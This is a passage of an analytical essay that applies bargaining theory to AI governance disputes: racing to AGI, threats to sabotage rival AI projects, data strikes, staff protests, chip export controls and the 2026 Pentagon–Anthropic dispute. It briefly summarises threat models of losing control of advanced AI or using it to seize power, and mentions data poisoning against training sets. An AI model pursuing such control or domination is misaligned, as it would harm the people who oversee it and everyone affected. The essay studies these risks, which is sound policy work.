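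Critch concludes that there is no point asking whose values a shared system ought to serve unless sharing is attractive enough to both sides. He adds that parties are more likely to give up if the bargaining is difficult. Any test for sorting threats from fair alternatives adds to that difficulty. A and B might both prefer almost any split to separate AIs, but if they must first settle what each owes the other, one of them may decide that it is quicker to build its own.

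### Using one's own means

Building its own AI looks like the standard legitimate walk-away option for A. A would use its own money, engineers and chips, and B would keep everything it has but face a new competitor.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and prefer many AI systems with different purposes to a single system that serves everyone's combined preferences. They argue that no developer with a realistic chance of building an impartial system has an incentive to do so, and that its creators would be likely to impose their own values on everybody else. On this view, separate systems can be a good result in themselves.

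A and B could therefore try a smaller bargain, in which each builds an AI for its own ends and they negotiate only over side effects. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that parties who agree on little else will still agree on minimum safety standards. How much the parties need to agree on depends on what the systems do. Two hospitals with separate scheduling assistants lose only the savings from sharing one, but two opposing armies with separate targeting systems have more to negotiate, because each system is designed to affect the other side.

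### Risk to people outside the talks

A's defence that it is using its own means is weaker if it builds in a hurry and its AI might harm other people. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) discuss countries that race to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best people in every cognitive field. They list several ways advanced AI could kill 100 million people or do comparable damage. People could lose control of it suddenly or gradually, a small group could use it to seize power, one country could start a war to stop another from getting it, or a series of disruptions could end in social collapse. They argue that racing makes all of these more likely, even for the probable winner, because countries that race give up some safety for speed.

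Most of the people at risk take no part in the bargaining between A and B. Suppose A could finish its own AI in one year by skipping safety tests, which would leave A with 40 points and B with 10. With the tests it would take two years, leaving A with 30 and B with 15. The Nash formula gives A 65 in the first case and 57.5 in the second. A gains 7.5 points for being willing to risk other people's lives, and the calculation leaves out the danger to them.

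A test based only on what A owes B would leave out the risk to other people. B might accept its own share of the risk, but it can't accept the risk on their behalf. In White's example, Gray wrongs Blue as well as Black by threatening to hurt Blue unless Black obeys. A doesn't intend to hurt anyone, but it too would gain in a negotiation from a danger to people outside it. Parties who object to A gaining this way can replace the hasty project with the careful one in the disagreement point.

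A could answer that it has to hurry because B will. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma between two countries. If neither races, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had.

They then revise the payoffs, because they think racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit and may not let the winner dominate the loser. A country that races alone gets 3, and if both race, each gets 1. (The numbers only rank each country's preferences.) A country now gains from racing only if the other one races too.

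The revised payoffs make it harder to predict what A would do if the talks failed. If A expects B to race, A will race too, and each gets 1. If A expects B to hold back, A gains nothing by racing, and each can get 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race. A could therefore cause the race that it uses as its excuse for hurrying.

### A rival meant to dominate

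An ordinary competitor takes some of B's customers but leaves B free to build, sell and refuse deals. A sufficiently powerful AI might end that freedom. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world a "decisive strategic advantage". Gauthier's proviso would forbid building an AI to dominate B, because A couldn't gain from dominating B if B didn't exist.

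Researchers disagree about whether AI could give anyone such a lead. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that progress may come without a sudden jump, that a rival could steal the leader's model, and that nuclear powers could probably still strike back. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a lead of a few months could become overwhelming once AI does all the research needed to build better AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that such fast research would make it more likely that nobody controls the resulting AI.

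B therefore has to judge A's project by what it might become. A may want only a good product, but that won't reassure B much. Hendrycks and Khoja write that an American promise to use such a system only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

A might also announce a project it doesn't intend to build. If its own AI would be worth only 15 points to A, less than the 20 it has now, A would drop the plan as soon as the talks failed. Under the would-do-anyway test, the disagreement point then returns to (20, 20). B can partly check A's intentions from outside, since a company that announces a data centre but never orders chips for it is probably bluffing.

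### Who could build one now

Few parties can truthfully say that they would build a leading AI themselves. Hendrycks and Khoja write that building one takes billions of dollars of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. A government with the money may still lack the chips if another country's export controls stop it from buying them.

Adapting an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, is much cheaper. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a gap of three months and 7 points.

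The real gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that holds for Epoch's index, the lag is closer to eight months. But the private results could exaggerate the gap, because testers may run open models through outside hosts that make them perform worse. The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture.

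In the running example, suppose A would build its own AI and B can't, but B could adapt an open-weight model that raises its no-deal payoff from 10 to 20. B's share of the shared system then rises from 35 to 40. If neither could build and both would adapt the same open model, their no-deal payoffs might rise equally, which would leave the split unchanged. Open models therefore give the most help to a party that has no better alternative of its own.

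B can also use the open model while the talks continue, so that model belongs in the disagreement point even if A's unbuilt AI is only an outside option. But B depends on somebody else to keep releasing good models. A few months' lag may hardly matter to a hospital but could matter a great deal to an army.

Countries that can't afford to build a leading AI on their own could build one together. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, briefly mentions a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory that European states fund jointly. Suppose three middle-sized countries are bargaining with A. Without a deal, if only A builds an AI, A gets 40 points and the three get 10 between them. If the three would respond with a joint project, A gets 35 and they get 25. This raises their combined share of a deal from 35 to 45.

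The joint project helps the three countries only if they stay together. If they divide 45 points equally, each gets 15, so A could offer one of them 18 to leave. If the other two can't pay for the project alone, they lose their fallback. The three countries also face Critch's problem among themselves, because they have to agree on what their joint AI will serve. The country that supplies most of the electricity could threaten to leave unless the AI puts that country's interests first.

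### Sabotaging a rival's project

A party that can't build its own AI may still be able to stop somebody else's. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state endangers every other state if it rushes to build AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, or wants to dominate others with it. They expect rivals to threaten to disable the project before it succeeds, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). States could begin with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to physical strikes on data centres. The threat would also give them leverage to demand information about each other's projects. Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are calling for attacks.

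The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power holds back because the other would retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja explain that under MAIM, a state would instead sabotage the project to stop it, whether or not anyone had attacked first. They compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

In the running example, suppose B threatens to sabotage A's project. An attack would leave each side with 5 points, because A would lose its investment and both would suffer from the conflict. The table compares an ordinary competitor with an AI that would let A dominate B.

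| A's project | What B does if talks fail | Disagreement point (A, B) | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competitor | Leaves it alone | (40, 10) | 65 | 35 |
| Ordinary competitor | Sabotages it | (5, 5) | 50 | 50 |
| Would dominate B | Leaves it alone | (40, −30) | 85 | 15 |
| Would dominate B | Sabotages it | (5, 5) | 50 | 50 |

If B's threat to attack counts, B gets 50 points whether A is building an ordinary competitor or an AI that would dominate B. With the ordinary competitor, B would have 10 points if it left the project alone and only 5 if it attacked, so it would threaten an attack only to win concessions. If A's AI would dominate B, B would lose far more by leaving it alone than by attacking it. B would attack even if A were never going to concede anything, so this threat passes the would-do-anyway test.

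Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a state would attack. They note that in 2018 the United States declared it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might then prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. If B has the same preference, its threat isn't credible and also fails the would-do-anyway test.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raise another problem in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), a commentary for the research organisation RAND that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its project whether it halts or is sabotaged, so the threat gives it little reason to halt. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still make a determined state spend money on protection and might push it towards less risky methods. A place in a shared system seems a better answer, because A would then get 50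 points for stopping and 5 for refusing.

B also has to know when to act. Wildeford and Delaney point out that AI development has no equivalent of a missile launch, so a country could advance in steps too small to provoke an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM's supporters admit. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as one clear line for B to act on. They don't think every line has to be exact. The threat of American retaliation appears to protect the US power grid from cyberattacks, even though nobody knows exactly which one would trigger it.

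Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect any such standoff to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. They also worry that if cyber defences improve so much that only missiles could disable a data centre, a state might fire at one because it wrongly believed that a rival was training a dangerous system there. They still think deterrence deserves study, because a race could also lead to nuclear war.

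### Threats in self-defence

Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description fits the attempt to dominate everyone else, and that threatening to stop such an attempt is self-defence. Both sides could be right about the threat, since on a factual account of coercion a threat can be coercive and still justified, as when a police officer threatens a gunman.

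Under Wertheimer's test, whether B's threat is coercive depends on whether A has a right to continue. If A has no right to expose B to domination or disaster, stopping A by proportionate means would not necessarily wrong it. But Wildeford and Delaney observe that most people now regard training an AI as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as governments come to understand the danger. If they are right, B's threat might fail a test based on accepted rights today but pass it in a few years.

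Self-defence also limits what B may demand. It could justify demanding that A stop, slow down or admit inspectors, since any of these might reduce the danger, but not demanding most of a shared AI's effort. Suppose sabotage would leave A with −35 and B with 5. The Nash formula would then give B 70 points, although B would get only 50 if A had no dangerous project and B made no threat. The parties could let B use its threat to stop the project but calculate the split from (20, 20), so that B gains safety but not a larger share.

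B's case is also weaker if it could protect itself without attacking. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to deter conflict through resilience. If B could protect itself well enough to have 0 points under A's AI instead of −30, its share would rise from 15 to 30 without any threat. To keep the peace, B would still have to accept less than the 50 it could get by threatening sabotage.

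The hardest cases are those in which both sides claim self-defence. Supporters of racing often say that their country must build AGI first because an authoritarian rival would otherwise use it to dominate the world. A could therefore call its project a defence against B, and B could say the same of its sabotage against A. Inspecting data centres and checking where chips are could show whether either side's fears are justified, and Hendrycks and Khoja think that the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept these measures. But Wildeford and Delaney warn that a government that negotiates under such a threat may seem to have given in to blackmail, which could prevent a settlement even when one would be in its interest.

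## Withholding data, labour, compute or service

Many people with a stake in an AI supply something the project needs. Writers can withhold their texts, engineers their work, governments their country's chips, and developers the finished model. Unlike an attack on a data centre, which most stakeholders couldn't carry out and wouldn't want to, withholding doesn't destroy anything that belongs to the other side. Under Wertheimer's test, such a refusal is harmless unless the other side has a right to the thing withheld. Other tests also depend on how the refuser got its power, or on what it would do if refusing won no concessions.

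### Data strikes and blocked crawlers

*Data Leverage* (2020), by Nicholas Vincent and colleagues, describes how the public can use the data it produces to put pressure on technology companies. In a data strike, people withhold or delete data so that a company has less of it to train and run its systems. Deletion does little if a model has already learned from the data, so the effect depends partly on whether regulators can make companies retrain or delete their models. Vincent and colleagues think a strike could work without much central organisation, as hashtag campaigns do. Leaders might also recruit the heaviest users, who have a disproportionate influence on many systems.

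Vincent and Brent Hecht later simulated what happens when users withhold their data from a company and also give it to a competitor. In some cases, contributions from 20% of users brought a small competitor to 80% of the best performance the original company could reach. A plain strike by the same users would usually hurt the company much less, because it would still have everyone else's data and each extra record tends to add less than the one before. But a language model learns from a large part of the web, so one person's posts have very little effect on it, and the owners of large archives have more power.

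Many website owners now refuse to let AI crawlers collect their data. A site can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 audit by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, found that within a year these requests had come to cover about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used training dataset, and more than 28% of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources. Because crawlers can ignore the file, the network company Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in July 2025 and started testing a system that lets sites charge for each visit. Sites that charge are asking for money rather than a change in how a model behaves.

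A protest at Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, was closer to a dispute about how their answers would be used. In May 2024 the site agreed to supply its content to OpenAI, and some contributors deleted or overwrote their own answers. The site restored the answers and suspended some of the protesters, because contributors had given it an irrevocable licence. Under Wertheimer's test, they were free to stop writing but not to take back what they had promised. They could reply that the licence requires credit to the author, which a chatbot rarely gives, and that few of them had expected anyone to train an AI on their answers.

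Some users go further and supply misleading data on purpose. Someone who floods a rival's system with false ratings is doing much the same as A when it corrupts B's training run. An artist who alters her own pictures to spoil any model trained on them has a better defence, because she changes only her own work and a developer that asked her permission could have clean copies.

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues for letting people who produce information bargain with AI companies as a group. A writer who refuses alone loses her fee without affecting the model, whereas thousands who refuse together might get better terms. But a joint refusal would fail the would-do-anyway test, because the writers refuse only to win concessions. If the developer would never concede anything, each writer would do better to take the fee.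 Competition law tends to forbid companies from organising such a refusal, although it usually exempts trade unions.

### Staff who threaten to leave

Google's staff have twice objected to military use of its AI, with different results. In 2018, thousands signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to improve American drone strikes, and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to work on AI for weapons or surveillance, but it dropped the pledge in 2025 (The Irish Times, *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use*, 2026). By April 2026 it was close to a deal for classified military work, without the safeguards that Anthropic had insisted on. More than 560 employees, and soon more than 600, wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to object.

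Their letter was a request. Financial Express' *'We call on you, Sundar'* quotes the line "we ask you to refuse", and the letter's reasons include harm to civil liberties and to Google's reputation. The signatories don't say in it what they will do if Pichai agrees to the deal. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, also makes a request. Because a request isn't a proposal, it can be judged without a baseline, and it doesn't change the disagreement point. It may still help an employer guess how many people would leave. Google signed the deal anyway, and Outlook Business' *DeepMind Workers Revolt Against Google's Pentagon Partnership* reports that the deal allows "any lawful purpose".

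After OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. They signed a letter saying they might move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Altman was back within five days, and most of the board left. The demand was about who should run the company, so it affected what OpenAI's models would do only by influencing who would decide that.

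Employees are normally free to resign, so the threat passes Wertheimer's test. Whether it passes the would-do-anyway test depends on how many of the 700 would have gone to Microsoft even with no hope of getting Altman back. The board could have replaced one employee, but losing nine-tenths of the staff would have left it with hardly any company to govern. People who had relied on the board to restrain OpenAI had no say in the letter, though they may have lost more by it than the directors did.

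The Google campaign turned from requests to organised pressure in May 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, British staff at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, asked the company to recognise two unions. They wanted Google to stop the Israeli and US militaries from using its AI, restore the old pledge, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. Staff also considered "research strikes", in which they would stay in their jobs but avoid work likely to significantly improve products such as the Gemini assistant.

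In November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, as Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports, citing WIRED. Google DeepMind replied that it had listened to supporters and opponents of a union and acted in good faith. According to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026), the union would represent 1,200 staff.

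The tests separate resigning from striking. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a research engineer, Sofia Liguori, resigned over the military contracts in October 2026. Google hadn't given way, so she was willing to leave without a concession. An ordinary strike fails this test because strikers give up wages only in the hope of a concession. This is awkward for the test, since most people think workers may strike for fair pay. A research strike could pass if the striker believes that a better Gemini would help to kill civilians, since that is a reason not to improve it whatever Google does in return. But the strike is a threat if the striker would happily improve Gemini even after Google ruled out concessions.

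Salaried staff owe their employer work, so a research strike might break a promise. British law protects a properly balloted strike if the dispute is mainly about matters such as pay, working conditions or how the employer allocates work. A demand for the right to refuse a project fits that description better than a demand to end all military sales. Google's staff could answer that the company first broke its 2018 pledge, and that some of them had joined because of it. But the pledge was an announced policy, which companies often change, and is weaker than a term in a contract. If it did create an entitlement, the staff's baseline is the situation in which Google still keeps the pledge.

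### Cohen's kidnapper

Suppose a laboratory's best safety researchers have no moral objection to their work but say they will do it only for twice the pay. They might argue that the public needs safe AI, that they won't make it safe for less, and that the laboratory should therefore pay them. The philosopher G. A. Cohen examined this kind of reasoning in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, his Tanner Lectures of 1991. His best-known example is an argument about a kidnapper:

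1. Children should be with their parents.
2. The kidnapper won't return this child unless the parents pay him.
3. So the parents should pay him.

A friend could offer this argument to the parents as sensible advice, but the kidnapper can't offer it as a justification, since the second premise is true only because he makes it true. Cohen concluded that whether an argument justifies something can depend on who makes it and to whom.

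He was criticising the claim that low taxes on high earners help the poor because talented people then work harder. An economist can say this to the poor without embarrassment, but if the talented say it, the poor can ask them why they won't work as hard at higher tax rates. The safety researchers would face the same question from the public. They may persuade the laboratory's accountant by saying they won't work for less, but that doesn't explain their refusal to the people at risk.

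Cohen didn't claim that high earners are as bad as kidnappers, or that anyone should force them to work. He accepted that people may need extra pay to do an especially unpleasant job, in which case their unwillingness isn't the whole explanation. He also accepted that people may pursue their own interests to a reasonable extent. Defenders of Rawls object that principles of justice apply to a society's main institutions, and that people within just institutions don't have to justify every choice of job to each other.

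The engineer who won't work on weapons tells Google that it will lose her if it signs. Like the kidnapper, she makes her premise true by her own choice. Unlike him, she can explain that choice to everyone concerned, even if someone who thinks military AI protects soldiers may find her reason mistaken.

Cohen's argument doesn't change the disagreement point. Researchers who would really leave unless their pay was doubled pass the would-do-anyway test, and the laboratory has to take that into account. The argument matters more to parties who want terms they can justify to each other, as under the thicker of the two standards Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss. Those parties might pay the researchers extra to keep them but wouldn't call the extra pay fair.

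### Chips that others would sell

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. The government forbids companies such as Nvidia to sell their own chips, so the restriction already stops willing sellers from dealing with willing buyers.

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let selected Chinese customers buy the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip though not the newest, with a 25% duty on each one, as Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports. In January the government published further conditions in the Federal Register (2026). Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive, the chips may not go to military users, and buyers must screen the people who use the chips remotely. The duty is a demand for money and the cap protects supplies for American buyers, so only the rules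 on users and uses have much to do with what an AI built on the chips would do.

Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a data centre needs a licence to rent more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese customers, and existing providers have 90 days to get one. The threshold is roughly equal to 760 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that exports of advanced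 chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says the rule prevents companies from getting around existing restrictions. China's foreign ministry called it "economic coercion" and interference in China's trade with other countries, according to dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips*.

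The rule doesn't offer to restore access if China does something in return, so it isn't a proposal to China. It still moves the disagreement point in any talks the two countries hold about AI. Suppose China would get 20 points without a deal, and losing a quarter of its computing power cuts this to 15. The American share of a deal would then rise by 2.5 points.

Whether that gain is legitimate depends on the third parties. Zimmerman's test is whether one side keeps the other from its alternatives, and China could otherwise rent chips from a Malaysian data centre that has paid for them and wants to rent them out. The American reply is that those chips wouldn't exist without American technology. Frankfurt's test gives either answer, depending on whether we imagine the situation without the rule, in which case China could rent the chips, or without the American contribution, in which case there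 would be none to rent.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier official advice that export rules didn't cover providing computing power as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Data centre companies that bought chips on that understanding can also complain, because they now face a new condition on using them. Their claim is better than that of a buyer who knew about the condition from the start, although the advice didn't promise that the rules would never change.

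The result of the would-do-anyway test depends on why Washington restricts the chips. If it wants to slow Chinese military AI, it would restrict them even if China never conceded anything. But it has also traded controls for other things. In November 2025 BIS suspended for a year a rule extending its controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* notes that this followed talks in which China suspended its own limits on exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets. Those limits have no bearing on whether an affiliate is a security risk. Still, the trade doesn't prove that the rule was a bluff, since a government may give up something it values for something it values more.

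Selling chips can also give the seller power over the buyer. Tom's Hardware reports that American officials seem to have concluded that H200 sales could slow China's efforts to make its own chips. Chinese regulators considered letting companies import the chips only if they also bought Chinese ones. Both governments appear to have understood that a buyer who stops developing alternatives has less to fall back on in later negotiations.

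### Leaving a market or a customer

Developers can withhold a finished model from a whole market. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI would try to comply with the European Union's planned AI Act but would stop operating there if it couldn't. Days later he said the company had no plans to leave. In 2024 Meta withheld new image-processing versions of its Llama models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation.

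No developer has a general duty to serve Europe. If obeying a law would cost a company more than it earns in the market, it would leave anyway, and its warning helps lawmakers. If the market would still be profitable, a company that says it will leave is using its European users' dependence to get a weaker law. The demand at least concerns the product it is threatening to withhold. But part of the burden of a concession would fall on the people the law protects, some of whom may never use the product.

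A smaller case ended in a bargain over use restrictions. In August 2026 SpaceX bought Cursor, a coding tool that offered models from several companies. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models on 12 November. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms. Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that Musk had also admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms by using outputs from OpenAI's models to train xAI's own. The contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided but withheld future models.

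Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". But he also said OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Users could still have paid OpenAI directly and connected its models to Cursor themselves, and Anthropic promised more computing power for its own models there.

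On 2 December the companies announced a new agreement. The tool, now called Grok Build, keeps OpenAI's models and gets the more advanced Astra, and OpenAI gets stronger protections for how others use its models and their outputs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*). The companies haven't disclosed the financial terms.

Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* calls the August notice a threat that OpenAI dropped in return for safeguards. OpenAI hadn't attached a condition to the notice, but it may have expected SpaceX to propose one. On 12 November, OpenAI extended access instead of ending it, perhaps because it had never wanted to lose the customer or because the talks were nearly finished. Clubic repeats TechCrunch's guess that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock-market listing. If so, the cutoff would have been costly for OpenAI,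 which makes it less likely to pass the would-do-anyway test.

Wertheimer's test is easier to apply. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel, and although Cursor trusted its supplier to be neutral, OpenAI had not promised that. OpenAI complained that the other side had broken its promises, and the protections it obtained concern what it was withholding.

### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose a developer supplies a hospital network with a model that reads scans. The developer will renew the contract only if it can decide how readily the model reports a possible cancer. A deal is worth 100 points to the two sides together. Without a deal, the developer gets 20 points, and the hospitals get 40 if they can switch to another supplier and 0 if they can't.

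| Why the hospitals can or can't switch | Developer's share if everything counts | Developer's share after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Another supplier is willing to serve them | 40 | 40 |
| No other supplier exists | 60 | 60 |
| The other suppliers have agreed with the developer to refuse | 60 | 40 |
| No other supplier exists, but the developer promised another year on the old terms | 60 | 45 |

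The developer gains 20 points from the hospitals' dependence, and under most of the tests it may keep those points if it did nothing to cause that dependence. McGregor would object, because patients' lives depend on the model.

In the third row, the suppliers have agreed to close off the hospitals' alternatives. Each would gain by selling to the hospitals if the agreement collapsed, so their refusal also fails the would-do-anyway test. The correction restores the 40 points the hospitals would have had with a competing supplier. In the last row, the hospitals are entitled to another year of service, which we assume would leave the developer with 30 points and the hospitals with 40.

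Suppose the developer also wants the model to recommend scanners made by a company it owns. How the model reports cancers is clearly connected to the service, since the developer may be liable for the model's mistakes. Selling scanners is not, so the parties could treat this term like the foundation's political one and refuse to bargain over it.

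## Government pressure on AI developers

A hospital network that dislikes an AI developer's terms can buy another model or go without. A government can also tell other companies what not to buy, and it may be able to order the developer to supply its model. In 2026, the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, was in a dispute with Anthropic over two restrictions on the use of its model, Claude. The department refused to buy Claude on those terms, told other companies not to buy it, and threatened to order Anthropic to supply it.

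### From a contract to a blacklist

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, most of which the two sides agree on. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, the policy for military users allowed some uses that the policy for ordinary customers didn't, such as offensive cyber operations, but it always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

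In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, and the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law didn't anticipate what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

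Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

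The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave some agencies six months to phase it out and threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it didn't help. Hegseth then announced the designation, said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge* that within hours OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon.

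Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, under two statutes. Under Secretary Emil Michael had negotiated for the department and written the memorandum behind the designation. On 4 March, he emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "we are very close here". They didn't reach a deal, and on 9 March Anthropic filed two lawsuits, one for each statute.

The sides may have disagreed less about how to use Claude than about who should decide. In February the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, and didn't want weapons that work without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). If so, the restrictions would have prevented little that the department wanted to do. It objected to letting a supplier forbid any lawful military use.

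### Three ways to press a developer

The government's moves affect a bargain in very different ways. Suppose the government and a developer are bargaining over the terms on which the government uses a model, with 100 points to divide between them. The numbers are invented, but they keep the harms in the same order as in the real case.

| What the government does if talks fail | Disagreement point (government, developer) | Government's share | Developer's share |
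|---|---|---|---|
| Buys another model | (30, 40) | 45 | 55 |
| Also bars its contractors from dealing with the developer | (25, 0) | 62.5 | 37.5 |
| Compels the developer to supply without restrictions | (60, 10) | 75 | 25 |

The government loses 5 points by barring contractors, because the contractors lose a useful tool, while the developer loses 40. Anthropic's own estimates suggest a gap of this kind. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, but the company told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

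The department's warning that it would stop buying from Anthropic was arguably a threat on a predicted baseline, because Anthropic could expect the department to remain a customer. It wasn't a threat under Wertheimer's test, because no developer has a right to a government's business. The warning also passes the would-do-anyway test if the department really wouldn't use a model with these limits. Hegseth's January instruction covered every supplier, which suggests he hadn't invented the requirement to pressure Anthropic.

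Trump's order to all agencies is harder to defend this way. The agencies that dropped Claude included the government's personnel office and the housing finance regulator, neither of which needed autonomous weapons. They would have kept using Claude if the president hadn't wanted to punish the company or make it give in.

Hegseth's post forbade military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unconnected with the military. Those companies would have gone on buying Claude without the ban, so the proposal counts as a threat under Frankfurt's test. It also counts as one under Wertheimer's if companies have a right to trade with each other unless a law forbids it, and the government later conceded that no statute gave Hegseth the power to impose the ban. Zimmerman's account also applies, since the department was cutting Anthropic off from customers who might have made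 up for the lost contract.

A narrower ban is easier to justify. Someone who pays for a house may tell the builder not to use a certain brand of wiring, and the department may care what goes into a weapon it has ordered. If it honestly thinks Claude might fail during an operation, it would exclude Claude from that work even if Anthropic would never concede anything. That reasoning doesn't extend to a contractor that uses Claude to write advertisements for its civilian products.

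The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept government orders and put them ahead of other customers' orders. A company that wilfully refuses commits a crime. But the rules that implement the Act let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The department never invoked the Act against Anthropic, so no court has had to decide whether that argument is correct.

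Compulsion is the clearest case of state power among the three and, on Anderson's enforcement account, of coercion. Yet it passes the would-do-anyway test more easily than the contractor ban. A government that compels supply gets the model it wants, so it has a reason to compel whether or not the threat frightens the developer. Under Wertheimer's test, whether compulsion is coercive depends on whether the state may requisition this kind of service. Many people accept that a state at war may take steel at a fair price, but fewer would agree that it may take a service for a purpose its maker thinks is dangerous, particularly if other suppliers are available.

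Hegseth's two warnings are also hard to reconcile. Calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk implies that the department must keep the company's products out of its systems, while invoking the Defense Production Act implies that it can't do without them. He may have been undecided, but he can't have believed both at once, so at least one warning probably served mainly to put pressure on Anthropic.

### Anthropic's refusal

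Trump and Hegseth both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the department. Anthropic was also making a proposal, which was to supply Claude only if the department accepted the two restrictions.

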